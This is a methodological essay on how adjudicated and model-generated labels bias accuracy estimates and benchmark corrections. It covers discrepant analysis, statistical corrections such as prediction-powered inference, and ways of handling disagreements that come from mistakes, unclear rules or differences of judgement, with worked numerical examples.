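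Tests that work in similar ways often miss the same patients. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reanalysed a trial of a rapid COVID-19 test. Compared with the standard PCR test, the rapid test seemed to miss 15.4% of infections. But PCR misses some infections too. If it finds 90% of them and never gives a false positive, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9%. The higher figure applies if it also missed every infection that PCR missed. No third test was involved, so this bias can arise without discrepant analysis, whenever the reference standard shares mistakes with the test being evaluated.

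A systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that experts typically advise against discrepant analysis, but researchers still use it. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third on the samples where they disagreed, and scored the first two against the majority result. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* was more careful. Its third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 conflicts and with the older one in 31. The researchers published these counts but changed no results, because the third test had its own weaknesses and was run only on the samples in conflict.

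### The same problem with models

In the earlier example, two annotators are each right on 85% of yes/no items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They are both wrong on 8.6% of items and disagree on 12.75%, and the adjudicator is right on 80% of the disagreements. We then score each annotator against the pipeline's final labels.

Both annotators match the key by definition on items where they agree, and exactly one of them matches it on each contested item. On average, each annotator therefore differs from the key on half of the contested items, or 6.4% of all items, and appears to be 93.6% accurate. If the errors are independent, the annotators disagree on 25.5% of items and each appears to be 87.3% accurate, which is much closer to their true accuracy.

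The adjudicator's accuracy plays no part in this calculation. If the annotators disagree on a share $d$ of items and share a mistake on $c$, then their average scores are

$$\text{apparent accuracy} = 1 - \frac{d}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{true accuracy} = 1 - \frac{d}{2} - c$$

The difference is exactly $c$, the rate of shared errors. The annotators would score 93.6% on average whether the adjudicator was perfect or flipped a coin, so a high score against adjudicated labels is not evidence that the adjudicator is accurate.

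The adjudicator affects how the two annotators compare. Suppose both are 85% accurate and each is right on half of the contested items, but the adjudicator sides with the first on 60% of them. The first annotator would then appear to be 94.9% accurate and the second 92.4%. A project that used these scores to choose between them would pick the first only because the adjudicator sided with it more often.

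Models from outside the pipeline have the opposite problem. The final labels in this example are wrong on 11.2% of items, so a model that never makes a mistake would score only 88.8%, almost five points below the two annotators. A new model that is right on 90% of items, with errors unrelated to the key's, would score

$$0.90 \times 0.888 + 0.10 \times 0.112 \approx 0.81$$

The second term is needed because a model gets the point on a yes/no item when both it and the key are wrong. The new model makes a third fewer mistakes than either annotator but appears to make about three times as many. If it shares some of the annotators' mistakes, its score rises, so a ranking based on this key partly measures how much each model resembles the annotators.

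These labels may still be good enough for a search tool or a training set. Both can often tolerate errors in 11% of their labels, and neither use compares models, so the errors can't favor one over another. When the labels are used for scoring, the simplest precaution is to leave the annotators, the adjudicator and closely related models out of the comparison. This removes the most direct advantage but doesn't make the answer key more accurate. If people have checked a random sample of the agreed items, the project can also estimate $c$ and subtract it from the annotators' average score.

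### Correcting a benchmark by checking only the disputes

Many benchmarks, which are standard collections of test questions with answer keys, contain wrong labels. One way to find them that takes little labeling effort is to run strong models on the benchmark and have people re-examine the items where a model's answer differs from the key. This is another case of discrepant analysis, in which the model is the new test, the answer key is the older test, and people resolve the disagreements.

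*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) checked 160 items from each of four collections in which each item asks whether a text is consistent with a source. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled every item, and averaging their results gave the ensemble's label. Where that label differed from the answer key, two of the researchers relabelled the item separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed any differences.

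The key turned out to be wrong on 6% to 21% of the items. The last two columns follow from the other figures:

| Collection | Ensemble contradicts key | Key found wrong | Ensemble's score, old key | Ensemble's score, corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 60.6% | 77.5% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 65.6% | 86.9% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
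| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 77.5% | 83.8% |

This worked well as a way to find mistakes in the key. The experts rejected the key's label on 28% to 62% of the disputed items, and on more than two thirds of those where the ensemble was over 95% confident. Hiding both labels kept the experts from favouring either side. The researchers also tried removing or reversing suspicious labels in training data without a human check, and models trained on the result improved by up to 4%.

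The corrected scores are less certain. The experts relabelled only the items on which the ensemble disagreed with the key. All other items kept their old labels, so the ensemble's score could rise but not fall. (Crowd workers also labelled 100 items from each collection, but their labels did not change the key.) For yes/no labels, the increase equals the share of the key's labels that the experts found wrong, as the table shows. Some of the gain is surely real, because the experts judged blind. But if the ensemble and the key share mistakes, the corrected score is too high and the count of wrong labels is too low.

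*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* followed a similar plan with weaker safeguards. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for made-up content in summaries, and two people reviewed the items on which the two models and the key did not all agree. The reviewers saw the original label and both models' reasons, and the models' labels could count in a final vote.

On QAGS-C, a set of 235 summaries, the two people re-examined 41 and changed the key on 22. GPT-5 mini's score rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The changes made GPT-5 mini correct on 16 more items but wrong on six where it had matched the old key and Gemini had not. A model's score can therefore fall when another model's disagreement with the key leads to a review, but the two people reviewed only items where at least one model disagreed with the key.

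The models' reasons probably mattered more than the vote. The two reviewers initially disagreed on only five of the 41 summaries, so the vote can have decided at most five. But they read the models' reasons before every decision. Both models contradicted the key on 21 summaries, and the reviewers sided with the models on 15 of them. The models may have been right, or the reviewers may have found a specific objection with a quotation hard to dismiss. The researchers write that the reasons can influence people's decisions. They could have distinguished between the two explanations by having two other people judge the same 41 summaries without the reasons.

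Nobody re-examined the other 194 summaries, so the models' higher scores don't reflect any errors in the key's labels for them. If both models and the key were wrong about ten of these summaries, GPT-5 mini's corrected score would fall back to its original 86.0%, and Gemini's would be 91.9%.

The study reports smaller gains on a second dataset, SummEval, but these are estimates. People reviewed the first 100 of 242 disputed summaries, and the researchers assumed the rest would follow the same pattern. The published gains are also smaller than the counts for those 100 summaries imply, so the QAGS-C results are safer to rely on.

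### A blind check with controls

*JEV-as-a-Judge* avoided several of these problems. The 183 items that a team member relabelled blind came from 990 items in three benchmarks. They included all 163 that Jev or GPT-6 Astra had got wrong according to the key, plus 20 controls, so the team member couldn't be sure that a model had disagreed with the key on any given item.

Relabelling reversed the ranking of the two models. Both were tested on 240 answers from HaluEval, where the task is to say whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Jev made 30 errors under the original key and GPT-6 Astra made 32. Under the new labels, Jev made 10 and GPT-6 Astra made 4. Much of the change came from 26 answers on which both models disagreed with the original key, because the evidence did not support the key's label on 24 of them.

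On the other two benchmarks, the person sided with GPT-6 Astra far more often than with Jev:

| Benchmark | Disputes between the models | GPT-6 Astra right | Jev right | Undecided | GPT-6 Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (400 items) | 29 | 17 | 5 | 7 | 3.0 points |
| JudgeBench (350 items) | 69 | 57 | 1 | 11 | 16.0 points |

The leads are more reliable than the corrected scores. When two models give the same answer to a yes/no question, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disputes can affect the lead. The lead on RewardBench is (17 − 5)/400, calculated the same way as the 3.2 points in the medical example, and it requires no labels for the items on which the models agree.

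The corrected HaluEval scores of 95.8% and 98.3% also depend on 204 answers on which both models matched the key. The 20 controls could help check such answers, but they were too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if all 20 had confirmed the key, as many as 14% of the 827 labels that both models matched could still be wrong. The controls were more useful for guarding against bias in the relabelling than for estimating the remaining errors.

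A team that wants a corrected score, not just a comparison, therefore also has to relabel a random sample of undisputed items. On QAGS-C, labelling 50 of the 194 undisputed summaries would have taken little more work than labelling the 41 disputed ones.

### How to estimate a rate from imperfect labels

The goal is often to estimate a rate, such as the share of answers that pass, or an effect, such as the difference between two systems. This doesn't require every label to be right. A random human-labelled sample can correct such estimates even if the pipeline is badly biased.

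Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a rate, it takes the pipeline's figure for the whole collection and adds the average difference between the human label and the pipeline's label in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the pipeline's label and $y$ is the human label, with 1 for pass and 0 for fail. The first sum covers all $N$ items and the second covers the $n$ items in the human sample.

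Suppose a pipeline passes 62% of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 400 of the 10,000. The pipeline passes 36 answers that the people fail, and fails 12 that they pass. The human pass rate on this sample therefore differs from the pipeline's by (12 − 36)/400 = −0.06, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 56%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human sample. The two labels differ on 12% of the sample, so the 95% margin is

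$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 - 0.06^2}{400}} \approx 0.033$$

or 3.3 points. There are three ways to report the result:

| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline's labels treated as true | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 56% | ±4.9 points |
| Pipeline plus correction | 56% | ±3.3 points |

The first estimate looks the most precise, but it's six points too high if the sample is representative, and its margin of error doesn't reflect that. For simplicity, the human labels alone and the corrected estimate both give 56% here, though in practice they would differ slightly. With the correction, the 400 human labels give about as much precision as 850 would alone, because the pipeline already explains much of the variation between answers.

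A better pipeline narrows the margin of error, and a bad one widens it without biasing the estimate. The method works even if nobody knows why the pipeline is wrong, but it requires a random sample that includes items the annotators agreed on. If people label only the contested items, the average difference leaves out every error the annotators share, as in discrepant analysis.

A project may still prefer to check contested items more often, as in the audit described earlier. It then has to weight the corrections. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), does this by giving every item an adjusted label:

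$$\tilde y_i = f_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - f_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the project chooses it for human labelling. In the audit, $\pi_i$ is 200/1,500 for a contested item and 200/8,500 for an agreed one. So a mistake found on a contested item counts 7.5 times, while one found on an agreed item counts 42.5 times because it represents many mistakes that nobody looked at.

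A single adjusted label can look absurd. For example, if the pipeline passed an agreed answer and a person failed it, the adjusted label is 1 − 42.5 = −41.5. But the adjusted labels are right on average, so a researcher can use them in place of the original ones in calculations such as regressions. The project has to set the selection probabilities itself, and every item must have some chance of being selected.

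### When errors differ between groups

The correction matters most when the pipeline makes different errors on the groups a study compares. Suppose the pipeline passes 70% of system A's answers and 66% of system B's. People then label 300 answers from each system and find that the pipeline's pass rate is nine points too high for A but three points too high for B, perhaps because the adjudicator comes from the same model family as A. The corrected rates are 61% and 63%, so A trails by two points instead of leading by four.

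If people and the pipeline differ on 15% of A's answers and 11% of B's, the margin of error on this difference is about 5.7 points, so the study can't show which system is better. With the uncorrected labels and a few thousand answers from each system, A's lead would have been statistically significant.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (September 2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it found an effect that the human labels don't show, missed one that they do show, or got its direction wrong.

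About 31% of the hypotheses led to a wrong conclusion with state-of-the-art models of the time, and about half did with small models. More accurate models did better, but high accuracy didn't remove the risk, and mistakes were most common when an effect was close to the threshold for statistical significance. The 31% is not an estimate for a current tie-breaking pipeline, because the study tested single models with various prompts, and those models are now more than a year old. But wrong conclusions from a pipeline would have the same cause, since the labeller's errors can easily differ between groups by more than the small difference being measured.

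Human labels gave important protection against false findings. The statistical corrections also helped prevent false findings, but they led to more missed effects. In the example with systems A and B, the correction removed a false lead but also widened the margin of error enough to hide a real difference of a few points. Only more human labels or a more accurate pipeline can reduce both kinds of mistake.

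Baumann and colleagues also found that someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt. A tie-breaking pipeline adds more choices, including the annotators, the rule for what counts as a disagreement, and the adjudicator. A research team can guard against this kind of manipulation by making all these choices before it tests the hypothesis, and by publishing the results from a second adjudicator alongside those from the first.

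## What if the annotators disagree because there is no single right answer?

Checking an adjudicator against human labels assumes that each item has a right label, but some contested items don't. An adjudicator that has to choose a label will still choose one for these items, and the final data will look as if the annotators had agreed.

### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose two annotators label complaints to a delivery company. They can disagree for three reasons:

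- **A mistake.** A customer writes that a parcel promised for Monday came on Thursday. One annotator overlooks the sentence and doesn't label the complaint "late".
- **An unclear rule or item.** A parcel came on the right day but four hours after the promised time, and the instructions don't say whether that counts as late. Or the customer writes only "finally got it", which doesn't say when the parcel was due.
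- **A difference of judgement.** The customer writes "I expect a call today". One annotator finds this rude and the other doesn't, although both understood the sentence and the instructions.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (August 2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews, makes similar distinctions. It also warns against treating all low agreement as error, because retraining or replacing annotators won't help if the task is ambiguous. The sources of disagreement can also overlap. *Beyond Consensus* (January 2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence differently.

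How common each source of disagreement is depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (October 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. Mistakes should account for a larger share of disagreements about questions of fact than about preferences like these.

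### What does a forced verdict do?

If one annotator made a mistake, a verdict can correct it, and a more capable model is more likely to get it right.

A more capable model helps less when a rule is unclear, because the missing information is how the people running the project want the rule applied, and that may not be written down anywhere. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tested this with 29 labels for what tutors do in maths lessons. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the instructions after being given cases on which six models disagreed, along with the models' reasons. These could show where the boundary between labels was unclear, but not which side the experts wanted. The models' combined labels matched the experts' on 53.4% of remarks with the original instructions and 53.1% with the rewritten ones.

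Even a consistent adjudicator can leave the data inconsistent. Suppose two annotators label 200 complaints about parcels that came on the right day but after the promised time, and each independently calls half of the parcels late. They agree on 100, of which 50 are "late" and 50 "not late". The adjudicator decides only the other 100, and calls them all late. In the final data, 150 parcels are labelled "late" and 50 "not late", although the cases are alike.

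When people differ in judgement, the stronger model's verdict replaces a range of views with one. If 60% of customers would find a message rude, the label "rude" is a reasonable summary, but a message that everyone finds rude would get the same label.

### A rule that left a point open

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, June 2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader had the question, the official grading rules and a reference answer.

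Three of the answers reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the section of law that decided the case. The rules give 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but don't cover missing citations. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two gave them 6 to 8. With three questions worth ten points each and a usual pass mark of 15, the choice of examiner could decide whether a candidate passed.

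The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct, and the explanations from the three models the researchers studied most closely all mentioned the missing section, so nobody had overlooked anything.

The researchers counted a model as siding with the two lenient examiners if it gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points. Of the 26 models, 22 did so and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The 22 lenient models included large and small ones from different developers, so a stronger adjudicator would probably have made no difference.

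Several of the 22 didn't fully share the lenient reading. The three closely studied models mostly gave 5.5 or 6, which the rules describe as acceptable but not good reasoning. The evidence is also thin because it comes from three answers to one question, and the "minority" is a single examiner.

The usual agreement figures would have been misleading. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but also works for scores. Over all 15 answers, alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models, so the models looked like much more reliable graders. Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Most of the models' apparent advantage came from taking similar sides on a question the rules didn't answer.

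### One set of ratings, three violation rates

Human adjudicators can change results just as much. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (October 2026), in *TenetBench*, tested whether AI models help people break professional codes of ethics, such as those for notaries and doctors. Each improper request had a harmless twin set in the same situation. Three specialists rated 660 answers to the harmless requests, and a human adjudicator settled what they left open. The share of answers that broke the code depends on how the ratings are combined:

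| How the ratings are combined | Answers that broke the code |
|---|---|
| The adjudicator's label is final | 13.6% |
| The majority decides, and the adjudicator only breaks ties | 18.9% |
| Every rating counts separately | 21.3% |

The first two figures correspond to 90 and 125 answers. The adjudicator settles ties in both cases, so the gap must come from majorities it overruled. On at least 35 answers, two or more specialists saw a violation and the adjudicator did not. The published figures don't show whether the adjudicator corrected mistakes or had a more lenient view of the code.

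The choice also affects how good the study's model judge looks. It found violations in 12.3% of the same answers, which is not significantly different from the adjudicator's 13.6%. Compared with the majority's 18.9%, it would seem to miss many violations. Anichkov and colleagues write that the agreement doesn't establish that either the judge or the people are right.

### When the adjudicators disagree

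Expert adjudicators may not agree with each other. Cecil and Freedman (September 2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. They split the answers into short sections. People looked for errors first, and GPT-5 then looked for any they had missed. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers separately adjudicated 834 sections, and the earlier readers had disagreed about nearly all of them.

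Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections. They agreed on 81%, but alpha was only 0.05. Both found an error in 90 sections. At least one found no error in the other 24, but they agreed on only two of those. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of the sections they both judged.

The two professions also had different standards. Medical experts found errors in about 84% of the contested sections and fact-checkers in about 75%. GPT-5 therefore appeared to find 71% of the errors when the answer key included the medical experts' verdicts, and 80% when it included the fact-checkers'. Cecil and Freedman recommend treating the verdicts as "an additional lens" on the data.

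The researchers acknowledge that their study can't separate slips from real differences of judgement. Some disagreement probably came from unclear rules too. Adjudicators sometimes counted missing information or a bad citation as an error, although the first readers' instructions didn't cover missing information and excluded checking references from the task. In 12% of their judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research.

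Adjudication was still useful. The first readers unanimously found errors in only six sections, and individual readers caught only about a fifth of the errors that the adjudicators later confirmed. Many of the original disagreements were therefore probably oversights, which a second look can fix.

### Alternatives to a verdict

**Rewriting the instructions** is the best response to an unclear rule, because it also affects the items that annotators happened to agree on. It requires someone who knows the project's goals. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, two experts each spent just under three hours labelling 60 contested remarks and explaining their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to revise the instructions, and accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.9%. Instructions the same experts had written by hand over six months reached 57.8%. The experts had also set the test labels, so the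 improvement shows that the models learned to label as these two people do, and other experts might label differently.

Written rules often leave out what the original team learned by talking to each other. Tai and Li (November 2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a project on how politicians claim credit for European Union decisions. The project's own coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders using only the published instructions reached about 0.43.

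A reworded label definition needs testing on every model in the pipeline. Tai and Li revised one definition to suit Google's Gemma. The change raised Gemma's F1 on that label by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average F1 across all labels by 0.035.

Changing the question can also change which items people dispute. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (January 2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had students judge the same chatbot replies by scoring each one and by choosing the better of two. The items with strong disagreement were mostly different in the two tasks. A disputed item therefore isn't necessarily ambiguous in itself, although random slips may explain part of the difference because only two people judged each item.

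**Keeping the distribution of labels** suits questions of judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive. The project stores the share of people who chose each label and scores a system on how closely it predicts those shares. *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, describes public competitions that do this with the Manhattan distance:

$$D = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

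Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $q_k$ is the share the system predicted. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive. A system that predicts 55% has a distance of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, while one that predicts 95% has a distance of 0.70. If the answer key held only the majority label, both systems would be marked correct.

Estimating how people's judgments are split takes many more human labels. With ten raters, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 points. Models are a poor substitute for human raters because their labels may not vary as people's do. In the Thai study, one examiner in three was strict, but none of the 26 models was consistently strict.

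**An "unclear" label** fits items that lack the necessary information, like the complaint that says only "finally got it", because rewriting the rules can't supply a missing date. But models tend to avoid such labels, so a project should check that its adjudicator uses them. The judge in *TenetBench* could answer "unclear" to any question, and had to if an answer had been cut short and it found no sign of what it was looking for. It never used the label on the 3,906 answers to improper requests. A later audit of all 9,450 verdicts found 123 that broke the rule about cut-off answers.

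**Sending the item to people** makes sense when the decision has serious consequences or needs knowledge that the file doesn't contain. One person's verdict on a question of judgement is only one view, so the project should ask at least two people and record each answer. For the Thai exam, the right person would be someone with the authority to decide what the grading rule means.

### Using disagreement to direct human effort

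Najera, Moon and colleagues (May 2026), in *When Models Disagree*, used disagreement to choose what people should read. Four models labelled 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Each model recorded whether the comment supported the proposal and what its main argument was. The models first described the argument in their own words, and then chose from 17 categories written by experts:

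| Models' labels | Own words | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagree on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues propose keeping every model's label and having people read the comments that the models interpret differently. With the fixed list, the last two rows contain 266 comments, or 21% of the total, which a small team could read in full.

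They argue that the fixed list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. For example, one shop worker wrote that the rule would burden small shops and make fresh food spoil. The models disagreed on whether the burden or the waste was the main argument, though the comment makes both. Letting annotators record more than one argument would remove this dispute without an adjudicator.

But some of the disagreement was probably error. With the fixed list, the models matched a human reader's choice of argument on only 41% to 70% of 150 comments. Some of the increase in agreement may also be a real improvement, since a shared list can settle differences that are only about wording.

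The study doesn't test whether this use of people's time produces a better summary of the comments, but it does show that a person can add ideas the models missed. One person labelled 40 comments, saw the models' labels, and then changed 21 of the original labels. Nine of the new labels expressed an idea that neither the person nor any model had proposed in the first round.

### The case for a single label

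Many applications need a single answer instead of a distribution. An exam candidate needs a mark, and a content filter has to show a post or block it. In these cases, a model that applies the same interpretation every time may be fairer than a panel whose verdict depends on who is working that day.

Models can be very consistent. The *TenetBench* judge returned the same verdicts in three runs on 300 answers. In the Thai study, Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost identical scores in three runs (alpha 0.998), though GPT-5.4 Pro varied more (0.877). A consistent judge comparing two systems applies the same standard to both, even if another standard would have been equally reasonable.

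This is a good argument for producing a final label, but not for discarding the others. If those are kept, someone who prefers the stricter reading can recalculate the results. Consistency also depends on keeping the same model, which its developer may withdraw. A written rule lasts longer, and annotators can also apply it to items that weren't in dispute.

### Sorting disagreements on a pilot sample

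Tai and Li sort errors by reading five to ten cases of each common confusion between labels. They compare models with existing human labels, but a similar procedure works for disagreements between annotators:

1. Draw about 60 contested items at random and group them by the labels in dispute.
2. Have two people read each item with the written instructions, without seeing which annotator chose which label.
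3. Ask them whether the instructions and the source clearly support one label. If so, the other annotator made a mistake.
4. If not, ask what is missing. It may be a fact about the item, or a rule that would settle similar cases.
5. If nothing is missing and the two readers still disagree, ask both to label the item again a week later. If neither changes their answer, treat it as a difference of judgement.

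Some missing rules can be worked out from the existing definition, while others need a new decision about what the label should mean. Tai and Li found a case of the first kind in instructions for labelling reports of political violence. The definition of "assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a note applied the label to any body found with bullet wounds. They added the targeting condition to the note and clarified when to use "other". On new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The person responsible for the project should make any new decision about a label's meaning, because a model's choice would change what the project measures.

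Suppose the readers attribute 33 of the 60 disagreements to mistakes, 18 to unclear rules or items, and nine to judgement. A better adjudicator should then help with about 55% of the disagreements, give or take 13 points. If 14 of the 18 unclear cases are parcels that came on the right day but after the promised time, adding one sentence to the rules could settle nearly a quarter of all the disagreements. The project should then test the annotators on new items, including some on which they would previously have agreed, to check that they follow the new rule.
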